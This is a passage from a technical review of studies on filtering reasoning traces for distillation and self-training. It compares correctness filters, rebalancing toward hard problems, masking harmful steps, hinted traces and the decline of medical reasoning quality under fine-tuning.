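| DS-1000 (data-science code) | 52.2% | 32.2% | 54.4% |
| τ²-bench retail (customer service) | 67.5% | 56.8% | 63.2% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 6.2% | 4.6% | 16.9% |
| Average | 40.5% | 20.5% | 42.1% |

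The model trained on filtered traces scored 21.6 points higher than the one trained on unfiltered traces, mostly because training on unfiltered traces lowered the starting model's score by 20 points. The filtered model beat the starting model by only 1.6 points. All of that gain came from SciCode, where the scores correspond to 11 of 65 problems solved, up from 4. On the other four tests, the filtered model averaged 0.6 points below the starting model.

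Ordinary coding mistakes do not easily explain the collapse without the filter. With the published settings of two passes in batches of 64, training on 1,181 samples takes only about 37 updates, yet GLM-4.6 lost 85% of its SWE-bench score by imitating its own work. Perhaps the unfiltered traces contained a cruder fault, such as stopping early or repeating a failed action, but the paper does not describe them. Besides selecting traces, the judge gave written feedback on failed attempts and allowed up to three revisions, so some of the kept traces may be corrected work that the unfiltered set lacked.

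Fine-tuning GLM-4.6 on other datasets also lowered its SWE-bench score. The score fell to 16.6% after training on 2,786 traces of single pull requests, presumably filtered in the same way, and to 18.4% after training on an outside dataset of 59,939 traces written by Claude and other models. A fall of this size can therefore have causes other than the missing filter.

*Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) found a similar pattern on much shorter tasks. Qwen3-4B wrote up to eight solutions per question and checked them without an answer key. For each solution, the model tried to reconstruct the question, checked the facts and logic, and then judged correctness. Each check ran up to five times, and a solution had to pass every time.

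On programming problems, training on unfiltered solutions made the model less accurate than before on both test sets, even though Lee and Liang had already removed incomplete answers. With eight solutions per question and five rounds of checking, accuracy rose from 45.1% to 49.0% on one set and from 37.5% to 41.9% on the other. On mathematics, the same settings gave an average gain of 8.4 points. The paper's headline figure of 16.7 points is the sum of the gains on two tests. When the verifier only judged whether each solution was correct, the gain was 4.9 points, so the quality of the checks seems to matter as well as their number.

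These comparisons don't hold the amount of training data constant. The method trains on every solution that passes, so stricter checking also reduces the data, and with few solutions per question, strict checking sometimes left too little to train on. The best settings also varied. On Humanity's Last Exam, four solutions and three rounds of checking gave a gain of 6.2 points, but eight solutions and five rounds gave only 1.5. The error bars reflect only repeated evaluations, so they don't include variation between training runs.

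In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) improved models' coding accuracy without checking any answers. They sampled one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, removed only empty responses and single-line stubs, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. Qwen3-30B-Instruct went from 42.4% to 55.3% on LiveCodeBench v6. All six models they tried improved on that benchmark, by 2.1 to 12.9 points.

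This is consistent with the averaging argument, because the training samples did not come from the model's ordinary distribution. Zhang and colleagues changed the sampling temperature and usually cut off the least likely tokens. Training on such samples teaches the model to avoid unlikely tokens where only one choice is sensible, while keeping several options open where different approaches could work. Adjusting the original model's temperature did not reproduce the gain, and the best setting they tried for Qwen3-30B-Instruct left it 11.8 points behind the fine-tuned version.

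They then deliberately made the data bad. At a high temperature with no cut-off, about 62% of the outputs contained no code that could be extracted, and many turned into gibberish partway through. Training on all of these outputs still raised accuracy by 5.7 points. The paper did not test training on filtered data, so a filter might have improved these results further. But the result shows that a gain over the starting model is poor evidence that a filter worked, because the model might have improved without one.

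Lee and Liang also excluded unlikely tokens when sampling, so that step alone can't explain why their models trained without filtering got worse. The two teams used different models, problems and temperatures, and Zhang and colleagues chose sampling settings for each model separately.

### How much do results vary between runs?

Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, show that chance can easily produce a difference between filters. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on its own solutions to geometry problems, using only complete traces of acceptable length with correct answers. One recipe kept all of these traces, another kept the trace that a trained verifier scored highest, and a third used a targeted mixture.

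In the first run, keeping every correct trace gave 60.1% accuracy on 386 easy and medium problems, and the targeted mixture gave 42.9% on 184 hard ones. With a different random seed, the same recipes gave 55.7% and 37.0%, which is 17 and 11 fewer correct answers. Re-evaluating one fixed model could also change its score by about three points, depending on how the software grouped the problems into batches. Unless the gap is large, a single run therefore can't show whether it is better to keep every correct trace or only the one the verifier scores highest.

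The most consistent recipe combined the verifier's scores with variety. For each hard problem, it kept up to four traces from different sources and of different lengths, using the scores to choose within each group. The resulting model reached 56.5% accuracy on hard problems, compared with 53.4% for an earlier teacher-trained model, when the team sampled 16 solutions and used the same verifier to help select an answer. All of these recipes start from correct answers, so the study compares filters but does not test the answer check itself.

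Agent experiments are often noisier because they use fewer tasks. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) reports a preregistered test of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on verified traces from a 27-billion-parameter teacher. The trained model solved an average of 23.0 of 46 unseen coding tasks over three seeds, compared with 20.0 for the untrained model. It did better on 18 tasks and worse on 12, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.18). Scores also depend on the software that connects an agent to its tools. Changing this software can move an agent's score by ten points or more, according to *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026).

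Noise on this scale could explain most of the differences in the teacher experiments, but it is unlikely to explain the drop of more than 50 points in SWE-bench accuracy in *daVinci-Agency*.

### Which explanations fit?

| Study | Who wrote the traces | Set sizes | Result | Information on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guha and colleagues, mathematics questions | teacher | matched | filtered set 1.6 points worse than random set | standard errors of 0.4 to 0.5 |
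| Yu and colleagues, mathematics | teacher | incorrect set 16% larger | incorrect set 0.9 points worse than correct set | no error bars |
| *daVinci-Agency*, agent tasks | self | matched | unfiltered set 21.6 points worse than filtered set | no error bars |
| Lee and Liang, programming | self | not matched | unfiltered below starting model, filtered about 4 points above | repeated evaluation only |
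| Zhang and colleagues, programming | self | no filtered set | unfiltered 2 to 13 points above starting model | gains on all six models |

In the table, leaving out the filter did serious harm only when models trained on their own traces. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the teacher was at least three times as accurate on the training problems as two of the students were at the start, so even its failed traces could move the students towards a more capable way of working. A model trained on its own traces has no stronger model to learn from. That would explain why unfiltered self-training should do little, but not why it halved a model's score in *daVinci-Agency*, so something else must have gone wrong there.

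Traces that suit the student can apparently help more than traces written by a stronger model. In Yue and Qu's study, Qwen2.5-7B scored 51.8% on the easy and medium problems before training, 51.3% after training on a 32-billion-parameter teacher's solutions, and between 55.7% and 60.1% after training on its own correct traces. The teacher wrote longer solutions, and the student often hit the output limit when it imitated them.

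The students also differed in starting ability. Most of Yu and colleagues' students were base models with little practice at writing long solutions, so almost any organised reasoning could help them. GLM-4.6 and Qwen3-4B had already been trained extensively for reasoning, so bad examples could harm them more. But the weak students trained on teachers' traces and these strong ones trained on their own, so we can't tell from the results whether starting ability or the source of the traces matters.

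Lee and Liang's unfiltered models got worse on ordinary programming problems, so the harm isn't limited to long agent tasks. Yu and colleagues also tested longer traces by switching their teacher to a mode that wrote about 9,000 tokens per solution instead of 1,300. Training on correct traces then gave an advantage of 0.5 points for the smaller student and 2.1 for the larger, compared with 0.6 and −0.4 for short traces. This may mean that errors matter more in longer reasoning, but results from two students, without error bars, are not enough to establish it.

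One agent experiment suggests that the choice of filter can matter even when another model writes the traces. *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* (2026) compares two ways of selecting traces of command-line work, presumably written by a stronger model than the student. One filter ran code to check the result, and the other relied on GPT-5.1's judgement alone. Students trained on the code-checked traces did better at every matched size from 1,000 to 8,000 traces, with the largest advantage up to 4,000. The comparison has no unfiltered arm, so it doesn't show how much either filter helped.

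The remaining explanation is that the rejected traces were worse in some studies than in others. This fits Yu and colleagues' near misses and the collapse of GLM-4.6, but nobody has graded the rejected traces from both kinds of experiment on the same scale. Zhang and colleagues' results with gibberish show that bad training text does not always harm a model. But their gain came from a change in how the model chooses among likely tokens, and it depended on excluding unlikely tokens at test time, so it is weak evidence about what a model learns from a coherent but wrong argument.

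The experiments therefore show that a model can improve by training on traces without correct final answers, and that leaving out the filter can do harm outside long agent tasks. They can't separate the effect of self-generated traces from that of a strong student or of badly flawed rejected traces, because *daVinci-Agency* differs from Yu and colleagues' study in the first two respects and probably in the third.

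## What does a strict filter leave out?

A filter judges each trace separately, but it also changes the mix of problems in the training set. With eight rollouts each, a problem that the model solves 90% of the time contributes about seven traces. A problem it solves 2% of the time contributes 0.16 on average, or about one trace for every six such problems. Suppose a pool has equal numbers of problems at four levels of difficulty:

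| Chance of success per rollout | Expected passes in 8 rollouts | Chance of at least one pass | Share of the kept set, keeping every pass | Share, keeping one trace per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.2 | nearly 100% | 59% | 37% |
| 50% | 4.0 | 99.6% | 33% | 37% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 57% | 7% | 21% |
| 2% | 0.16 | 15% | 1% | 5% |

If the developers keep every pass, 92% of the traces come from the two easier groups. More rollouts do not change this mix, because the number of passes grows in proportion in every group. Keeping only one trace per problem evens out the mix, especially with many rollouts, but each extra rollout then raises contamination.

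Adding a process check to the filter can skew the training set further toward easy problems, because it would remove a larger share of the good traces on hard ones. Every process check tested on *ProcessBench* passed a smaller share of sound solutions on olympiad problems than on grade-school problems.

### Sampling hard problems more often

In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this bias in MetaMathQA, a training set with solutions written by GPT-3.5. The original MATH training set has more problems at the hardest level than at any other. In the part of MetaMathQA they examined, however, 51.1% of the problems at that level had no correct solution, and the level supplied only 10.5% of all solutions.

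To fix this, they kept sampling until hard problems had enough correct answers. A separate model, DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, generated the traces, and the filter checked only final answers. One version aimed for 40 correct traces per problem. Another collected traces in proportion to how often the generator failed on each problem, with up to 192 for the hardest and at least one for the easiest. They compared both with a set built from the same number of attempts at each problem. All three sets had about 590,000 examples, so dataset size can't explain the results. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

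| Student | Equal attempts | Equal correct traces | More traces for harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3% | 37.4% | 38.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2% | 38.7% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3% | 49.2% | 49.4% |
| Llama3-70B | 48.5% | 49.1% | 49.3% |

Favouring hard problems added 4.5 points for the two weaker students but only about one point for the stronger ones. Tong and colleagues suggest that the stronger models had already learned most of what they could from these problems. All four students also lost between 0.6 and 1.4 points on the easy GSM8K problems.

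Hard problems seem to need many traces each. Guaranteeing at least one correct trace per problem in the equal-attempts set made little difference on MATH. For easy problems, even one trace each helped a lot. The same guarantee raised GSM8K accuracy by about 8 points in small training sets that otherwise favoured hard problems.

The method needs a lot of sampling. The team generated about 150 million rollouts, which took 160 days of computing on one A100 GPU, and kept fewer than 1% of them. They met their target for over 95% of problems. They estimate that a little over 15 million rollouts would have met the target for 90% of problems.

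Rebalancing toward hard problems probably also raises the share of kept traces with unsound reasoning, because sound traces are rarer among attempts at those problems. *DART-Math* did not check the reasoning, so we can't tell by how much.

Later methods try to reach hard problems with fewer rollouts. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes sampling in stages, for example two attempts at every problem, ten at those still unsolved and 100 at the remainder. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) makes attempts more varied by injecting random embeddings, vectors like those that models use to represent tokens. On 32,737 problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct had solved at most once in four attempts, ordinary sampling found a correct trace for 23.75%, and the new method found one for 49.68% with the same number of rollouts. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct traces from the new method gave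 accuracy only 1.66 points higher than fine-tuning it on those from ordinary sampling.

Aichberger, Goliński and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems*, start from a failed trace. They find early steps where the model was uncertain and prompt the same model for a different step, giving it the correct answer with an instruction not to reveal the answer. The model then finishes the solution without seeing the answer. Of 6,200 problems that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had failed at first, this method solved 48%, compared with 35% for ordinary sampling with the same number of completed traces.

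Showing the answer carries the same risk of unsound reasoning as STaR's hints, because the filter checked only final answers. In a smaller test, the method recovered 170 problems, while resampling the chosen steps recovered 148. Without the reference answer, the method recovered 155 to 158, so more than half of its advantage over resampling depended on the answer.

The benefit for training is also uncertain. Llama models fine-tuned on these traces outscored models trained on ordinary samples in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 5.1 points, when a problem counted as solved if any of 33 attempts was correct. However, the new training sets were not matched in size, and the team used the test scores to choose which checkpoint to report. Adding ordinary samples for the failed problems had changed the six scores by only −0.6 to +2.1 points compared with training only on problems solved at the first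 attempt.

### Long traces and varied answers

Hard problems often need long traces, so a correctness filter can also remove much of the longest reasoning. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hint Tuning*, report a case where this may have hurt. To teach a reasoning model to write less, they had it write a trace for each of 1,000 difficult problems, then cut each trace to the shortest opening that let a related non-reasoning model find the answer. If no opening was enough, they kept the whole trace. They then fine-tuned the reasoning model on the resulting traces.

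| Training traces | AIME25, 30 problems | HMMT25, 30 problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% (22 problems) | 40.0% (12) |
| All 1,000 | 50.0% (15) | 53.3% (16) |
| Only the 421 with correct answers | 43.3% (13) | 33.3% (10) |
| All 1,000, with random words as section tags | 56.6% (17) | 43.3% (13) |

Training on all the traces beat training on only the correct ones by two problems on one competition and six on the other. But the unfiltered set was more than twice as large, and no control model was trained on 421 randomly chosen traces. Replacing the section tags with random words, which should hardly matter, changed the scores by two and three problems.

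The larger gap looks especially unreliable. In the paper's main results, which average 16 attempts per problem, what appears to be the same model trained on unfiltered traces scored 59.4% on AIME25 and 32.7% on HMMT25. The HMMT25 score is slightly below the 33.3% scored by the model trained only on correct traces.

Fan and colleagues think the filter did harm by removing long, exploratory traces. They report that trace length had a standard deviation of about 36,300 tokens in the full set and 8,300 in the correct subset. Their explanation is plausible, but these numbers support it only weakly. The caption of the chart they cite describes a comparison with traces from DeepSeek, not with the correct subset. A standard deviation of 36,300 also requires some traces to exceed 70,000 tokens, and the training limit was 32,768, so the model can't have trained on those traces whole.

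Filters unrelated to correctness can also remove useful training data. In *OpenMMReasoner*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a large teacher model write eight rounds of solutions to questions about images, and kept about 583,000 traces whose answers passed two checks. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on all of these traces averaged 55.2% on three benchmarks. Removing very short traces before training lowered the average to 54.2%, and filtering by difficulty lowered it to 51.3%.

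Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower score to less varied answers, but the smaller amount of data may be enough to explain it. Student models trained on one, two and four rounds of the teacher's solutions scored 50.5%, 52.7% and 52.9%, so the difficulty filter lowered the score about as much as discarding most of the traces at random might have.

### Training on part of a failed attempt

A failed trace usually contains many good steps. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) argues that problems with both successes and failures are particularly informative. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, keep failed coding attempts but exclude the bad steps from training. If $a_t$ is the model's action at step $t$, the training loss is

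$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_t w_t\,\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid\text{everything before step }t),$$

with $w_t=0$ for a harmful step and $w_t=1$ for any other. The harmful step stays in the text that the model reads. If an agent breaks a file and then repairs it, the student can learn the repair without learning to break the file.

The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on 5,000 teacher-generated traces that fixed the software bug and 5,000 that did not. Claude 4 Sonnet judged the individual steps without knowing whether the attempt had succeeded. Judging 5,000 traces cost $660.

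| Training traces | Bugs fixed, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failures | 28.5% |
| 5,000 failures, harmful steps masked | 29.7% |
| 5,000 successes | 30.9% |
| Successes and failures | 28.5% |
| Successes, and failures with harmful steps masked | 32.2% |
| Both, with harmful steps masked in both | 29.4% |

In the paper's main results, masking raised the score by 3.7 points and discarding failures raised it by 2.4, both compared with training on all 10,000 traces without masking. Masking therefore beat discarding by only 1.3 points (95% interval 0.4 to 2.3), and it used twice as many traces. This advantage is uncertain because changing the training seed moved the score by about 1.1 points on average. The 3.7-point gain is stronger evidence that masking helps, because the models with and without masking were trained on the same traces.

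Failures alone brought the student about 90% of the improvement that successes did, much as in Yu and colleagues' mathematics experiments.

On 444 steps that the team labelled by hand, the judge found only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it marked as harmful were not. These errors may explain why masking steps in successful traces lowered the score from 32.2% to 29.4%. The judge was instructed to compare each step with the shortest correct solution it could come up with, so it may have rejected detours that helped to find the bug.

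*SWE-Lego* (2026) reports the opposite result for good traces, where masking errors added more than 2 points. It masks only actions that produced a terminal error message, such as invalid function calls, except those that run tests or reproduce bugs. These messages are probably a more reliable sign of a mistake than a language model's judgment, although the two studies also differ in their data and training.

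### Help where the model gets stuck

Masking can use only steps that the teacher has already written. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) intervene while the teacher is still writing the trace, so that the trace can reach a solution. Their teacher is Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking and their student is Qwen3-4B-Instruct. A tutor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checks the teacher's progress against a human-written solution.

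When the teacher stops making progress, the procedure cuts the trace back to its last useful paragraph. The tutor adds a hint in the teacher's style, and the teacher continues from there. The first hints name only the next goal. If the teacher is still stuck, later hints suggest a method and eventually carry out the missing step. For the first 200 tokens after a hint, the software prevents the teacher from ending its reasoning or changing course with words such as "Wait".

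This produced 2,130 traces with accepted solutions from 2,500 competition problems. The teacher needed no hints for 768 of those traces. Mahdavi and colleagues then trained the same student on five sets and tested it on 90 AIME problems and 45 proof problems, with the proofs graded from 0 to 7.

| Training set | Traces | AIME accuracy | Mean proof score | Proof attempts scoring at least 6, of 1,440 |
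|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traces written without help | 2,500 | 60.6% | 0.97 | 20 |
| Only the correct ones | 768 | 59.9% | 1.04 | 29 |
| All accepted traces, with hints where needed | 2,130 | 61.5% | 1.21 | 25 |
| Same, without damaged traces | 2,009 | 64.4% | 1.15 | 41 |
| Same, also without excessive hints | 1,790 | 64.2% | 1.14 | 45 |

Training on only the correct traces worked about as well as training on all of them, with less than a third of the data, so the filter did little harm here. After damaged traces were removed, the set with added hinted traces beat the correct-only set by 4.6 points on AIME, and the confidence interval for that difference excludes zero. Its 0.11-point advantage on proofs could be chance (95% interval −0.01 to 0.23).

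The hinted set was also 2.6 times as large and included help from a stronger model and from human solutions, so the comparison shows only that repaired traces can be worth adding, not that they are as good as traces the teacher completed alone.

The team's own filters targeted specific faults and removed only a small share of the traces. The first removed 121 traces, mostly ones that an automatic shortening step had damaged. AIME accuracy rose by 2.9 points and high-scoring proofs became more common, but the mean proof score fell slightly. The second removed 219 traces in which the teacher had received the strongest hints without making progress. Scores barely changed, but the number of proof attempts that ended without being cut off rose from 820 to 927. The published intervals cover variation between problems, not between training runs, so a repeat might give different results.

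### How selection builds up over rounds

When a model trains repeatedly on its own filtered traces, the filter's effect on its choice of methods compounds. Suppose a model uses two methods equally often, and the first passes the filter 60% of the time and the second 40%. If training makes the model copy the mix of kept traces exactly, the odds of it using the first method grow by a factor of 1.5 each round. After five rounds it uses the first method 88% of the time, and after ten rounds 98%. The second method nearly disappears even if it is the only one that works on some harder problem. The loss of variety that Zeng and colleagues saw in *B-STaR* fits this pattern.

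Qiao and colleagues also derive how fast variety falls in their model when training keeps all earlier data. After $t$ rounds, the variance falls at least as fast as $t^{-\psi}$, up to a constant, where $\psi$ depends on how strict the selection is. With $\psi=0.5$, for example, a hundred rounds would leave about a tenth of the variance.

Their main experiments use images, and the results vary by dataset. They trained image generators for ten rounds and selected new images by comparing them with a reference set that overrepresented some classes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, random selection ended with a diversity score of 0.48, and three standard filters ended between 0.35 and 0.47. On a set of celebrity faces, the same filters ended between 0.46 and 0.51, well above the 0.28 for random selection. Combining information from ten separate reference sets raised the diversity score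 on both datasets.

A looser threshold may only delay the problem. In the linear model of *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, repeated training eventually brings the model to the verifier's estimate of the truth. The filter's strictness changes how quickly this happens but not where the model ends up. Therefore, if the verifier is biased, early improvements level off and may reverse.

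Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, observed the build-up of easy questions in reasoning traces. They trained Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, a vision-language model, for five rounds on its own correct answers to mathematics questions with images. The original questions were spread fairly evenly over five levels of difficulty, but the easiest level made up 51.1% of the kept traces and the hardest was almost absent. Over the rounds, questions that the model always answered correctly took up a growing share and displaced those it answered correctly one time in four.

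Part of that shift is expected, since an improving model solves more questions. The change in length is more worrying. Responses to the hardest questions became 56.5% shorter, falling to an average of 136 tokens, which was shorter than responses to the easiest ones. More sampling did not prevent the eventual stall. Making 16 attempts per question beat making four by 3.9 points after the first round but was 0.4 points worse after the fifth.

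Rebalancing the traces across questions helped a little. With eight attempts per question, ordinary repeated training ended at an average of 41.0% on three tests. Keeping at most four correct traces per question gave 41.8%, and sampling failed questions again gave 42.5%. Repeating the traces from hard questions until every solved question had equal weight gave 42.8%. Repetition adds no new solutions, so the balance of questions seems to matter in itself. But repetition also gives the most weight to traces from questions the model rarely gets right, where a correct answer is most likely to be a lucky guess.

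## Can answers improve while the written reasoning gets worse?

Answers can improve while the written reasoning gets worse, at least in medicine. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on reasoning traces from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The questions came from MedQA, a multiple-choice test based on US medical licensing exams. After training, Qwen3-8B chose the right option more often, but a language-model judge found errors in half of its reasoning steps, up from under a third.

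Jiang and colleagues kept only teacher traces with correct answers, though they mention using this filter in the main experiment only in an appendix on science questions. Their study therefore shows that reasoning can get worse even after fine-tuning on filtered teacher traces. They trained no comparison model on unfiltered traces, so the study does not show that the filter caused the decline.

### Judging one step at a time

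For each of 1,273 test questions, the team took one trace from each model and split it at its numbered steps, or at paragraphs if it had none. The judge, Kimi-K2.6, received the question, the options, the correct answer and a single step. It labelled the step correct, wrong or uncertain, with instructions to ignore tone and confidence. It did not receive the rest of the trace, so a persuasive overall argument could not affect the label. The error rate excludes uncertain steps, which were about 9% of the total.

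| Measure | Student before training | Student after training | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, majority vote of 64 attempts | 74.7% | 84.4% | not given |
| Accuracy, average single attempt | 71.4% | 76.2% | not given |
| Steps judged wrong | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |
| Wrong steps per trace | 2.4 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| Correct steps per trace | 5.6 | 3.2 | 4.5 |

(The last two rows divide the published totals by the number of questions.)

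Single attempts improved by only about 5 points, so half of the gain in majority-vote accuracy comes from the voting. The trained student's error rate rose both because it wrote about a third more wrong steps per trace and because it wrote 43% fewer correct ones.

### Would another judge agree?

With two other judge models, the error rate on the first 500 questions also rose after training, but it was much lower. It went from 9.7% to 17.3% with GLM-4-32B and from 18.2% to 26.0% with Hunyuan-A13B. The 50.3% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many steps are false. These two judges are also weak support for the increase, because they labeled more than half of the steps uncertain. If every uncertain step counted as correct, the increase would shrink to 1.6 points with GLM and 0.25 with Hunyuan, but would still be 18 with Kimi.

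The error rate found by Kimi, the judge, also rose after training in several checks. When Kimi could not see the correct answer, the rate rose from 28.8% to 46.2%. The team also reversed the two models' usual styles by having the original model's steps rewritten as flowing prose and the trained model's steps as a numbered outline. The rates were then 26.1% for the original model and 47.7% for the trained model, so style alone does not explain the increase.

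A clinical expert also marked 150 steps in a blinded check. Reweighted to match the full set of steps, the error rates were 27.4% for the original student, 40.7% for the trained student and 2.4% for the teacher. The order matches Kimi's, but the paper gives no margin of error. If the expert saw about 50 steps from each model, chance could easily explain the 13-point gap between the two students, but not the gap between the trained student and the teacher.

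### What would an answer filter keep?

If developers used the trained student to write the next training set, an answer check would keep 943 of its 1,273 traces on these test questions. In the kept traces, 40.5% of the judged steps were wrong. That is lower than the 50.3% across all the student's traces, but still more than twice the teacher's error rate.

The fairest comparison uses the 784 questions that the student answered correctly both before and after training. On these, the share of wrong steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. The average number of wrong steps in a kept trace rose from 1.8 to 2.3, while the number of correct steps fell from 6.2 to 3.8. Hand checks had already found unsound reasoning behind many correct answers. The medical result shows that fine-tuning can make such reasoning more common on the same questions and under the same filter. The developers would see an improvement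 in their usual figures, with the yield per rollout rising from about 71% to 76%.

### Where did the effect stop?

Jiang and colleagues repeated the audit with other students, a weaker teacher and other tests:

| Student and test | Accuracy before and after | Steps judged wrong before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, MedQA | 74.6%, 80.8% | 31.5%, 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, MedQA | 81.8%, 84.2% | 22.8%, 30.6% |
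| Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | 66.8%, 73.6% | 31.2%, 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B, MedQA | 48.6%, 67.6% | 56.5%, 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B with a weaker teacher, MedQA | 74.7%, 78.8% (majority vote) | 30.6%, 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, MedMCQA (medical exams) | 59.6%, 59.4% | 32.2%, 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, MedBullets5 (clinical cases) | 53.4%, 57.4% | 65.5%, 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 92.4%, 92.6% | 6.7%, 11.3% |
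| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge (school science) | 92.6%, 94.6% | 9.2%, 8.6% |

The effect disappeared on school science questions and reversed for Mistral-7B, the weakest student. It shrank in mathematics but did not clearly disappear. Jiang and colleagues do not count GSM8K as an example of the effect because the teacher's steps were wrong more often than the untrained student's (8.8% against 6.7%). The student's step error rate still rose after training, while its answer accuracy stayed flat. The size of that rise is uncertain because the judge gave no verdict on 13.5% of the trained student's steps, compared with 0.7% of the untrained student's.

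Their explanation is that a short answer places few constraints on a long justification. Choosing the correct letter out of four doesn't confirm every symptom, mechanism and excluded diagnosis in a medical trace. A capable student model learns to write like an expert without the knowledge to get each claim right. Mistral-7B still lacked basic competence at the task, so the teacher's traces improved both its answers and its reasoning steps. In school science, the justification is short and closely tied to the answer.

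The improved answers fit this account. The majority vote changed from wrong to right on 159 questions, and on 123 of them the correct option had already been the second most common answer. A small shift between answers the student was already giving can change the vote without much new medical knowledge.

The team also tested whether the trained student picks an answer first and then justifies it. Before writing any reasoning, the student gave its eventual answer an average probability of 0.64, down from 0.75 in the original model, so it seems to commit to an answer later than before. The team doesn't claim to have found the full cause.

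The students' errors probably don't come mainly from copying the teacher's mistakes. The student trained on DeepSeek-V3.2's traces made errors in 50.3% of its steps, although the teacher made them in only 17.3%. The student trained on traces from Qwen3-14B, the weaker teacher, made errors in 41.1% of its steps. Qwen3-14B had an error rate of 31.5% when the team audited it as a student, so it apparently made more errors than DeepSeek-V3.2 but produced a student that made fewer. If so, filtering the teacher's traces more strictly would not be enough, and developers would also have to check what the student writes after training.

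An earlier paper, *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025), found a similar pattern with a different measure. Fine-tuning raised accuracy in medicine and mathematics, but the information gained from the reasoning steps fell by 38.9% on average compared with models that had not been fine-tuned.

### Traces written with the answer in view

The medical teacher model had to find its own answers. Some pipelines instead show the model the correct answer, as STaR does for problems the model can't solve.

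*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of this practice. Qwen3-8B wrote two traces for each of 935 mathematics problems, one from the problem alone and one after being shown the answer and asked to reason towards it. All the traces had correct answers. The team then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B separately on each set. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the model trained on ordinary traces scored 95.1%, almost exactly its starting accuracy, while the model trained on answer-shown traces scored 78.9%. On 60 harder AIME problems, the scores were 71.7% and 44.4%.

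Most of the harm came from asking the model to reason towards the answer. When the prompt still showed the answer but told the model to derive the solution first, accuracy on MATH-500 was 90.7%. Two more neutral instructions gave 93.7% and 94.3%.

One symptom was that the model stated the answer within the first fifth of its reasoning in 47% of answer-shown traces, compared with 27% of ordinary ones. Filtering out these early-answer traces helped only partly. A model trained on the remaining 497 scored 86.2%, against 94.8% with ordinary traces for the same problems. Training on only the 438 early-answer traces gave 64.2%. Deleting only the line that first stated the answer from each of those traces raised the score to 88.8%, so that line caused most of the loss.

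Lee and colleagues also tried a version of STaR, which adds traces the model writes after seeing the answer, but only for problems it had failed. This lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 95.2% to 91.2% and a weaker model's from 92.2% to 90.7%. STaR's original gains came from GPT-J, which had far more to learn from problems it couldn't solve.

They found no clear loss of accuracy on two multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science. But they checked only the answers on those tests, and the medical audit shows that multiple-choice accuracy can hold steady or rise while the reasoning gets worse.

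A model that is given an answer to reason towards can support that answer even when it is wrong. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) replaced the correct answer in a teacher's prompt with a randomly chosen wrong one. The teacher's trace ended at that wrong answer in 59.1% of cases, about 46 percentage points above chance.

### "Ground truth is X"

A teacher model that is shown the answer sometimes mentions it in its reasoning traces. In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter teacher 18,388 patient cases with their diagnoses and told it to use the diagnosis explicitly only at the end of its reasoning. The teacher still wrote sentences such as "I think the ground truth is Nemaline myopathy", where "ground truth" means the diagnosis it had been given. They then trained a student model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct,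 on these traces.

The student learned to write the phrase even though its prompts never included a diagnosis. In a test on 2,000 new cases, it wrote a phrase like "ground truth is X" in 33.9% of its outputs, and 89.1% of those named the wrong disease. It then repeated the wrong name in its final diagnosis about three-quarters of the time, so roughly 450 of the 2,000 outputs ended with a wrong diagnosis that the student had presented as established fact.

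The team used a text-matching filter to delete the phrases from the same traces, then trained a second student on them. This student wrote the phrases in only three of its 2,000 outputs. Its accuracy was 19.6%, compared with 17.2% for the first student, a gain of about 47 correct diagnoses. The teacher scored 15.5% when it wasn't given the answer. The second student was clearly more accurate than the teacher, but the first student's lead over the teacher could be due to chance.

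The net gain of 47 cases is more informative than a breakdown of the gain by what the unfiltered student wrote. The filtered student got about 48 more cases right where the unfiltered student had named a wrong "ground truth", and 20 fewer right where it had named the correct one. But this sorting largely separates the unfiltered student's failures from its successes, so almost any other model would look better on the first group and worse on the second.

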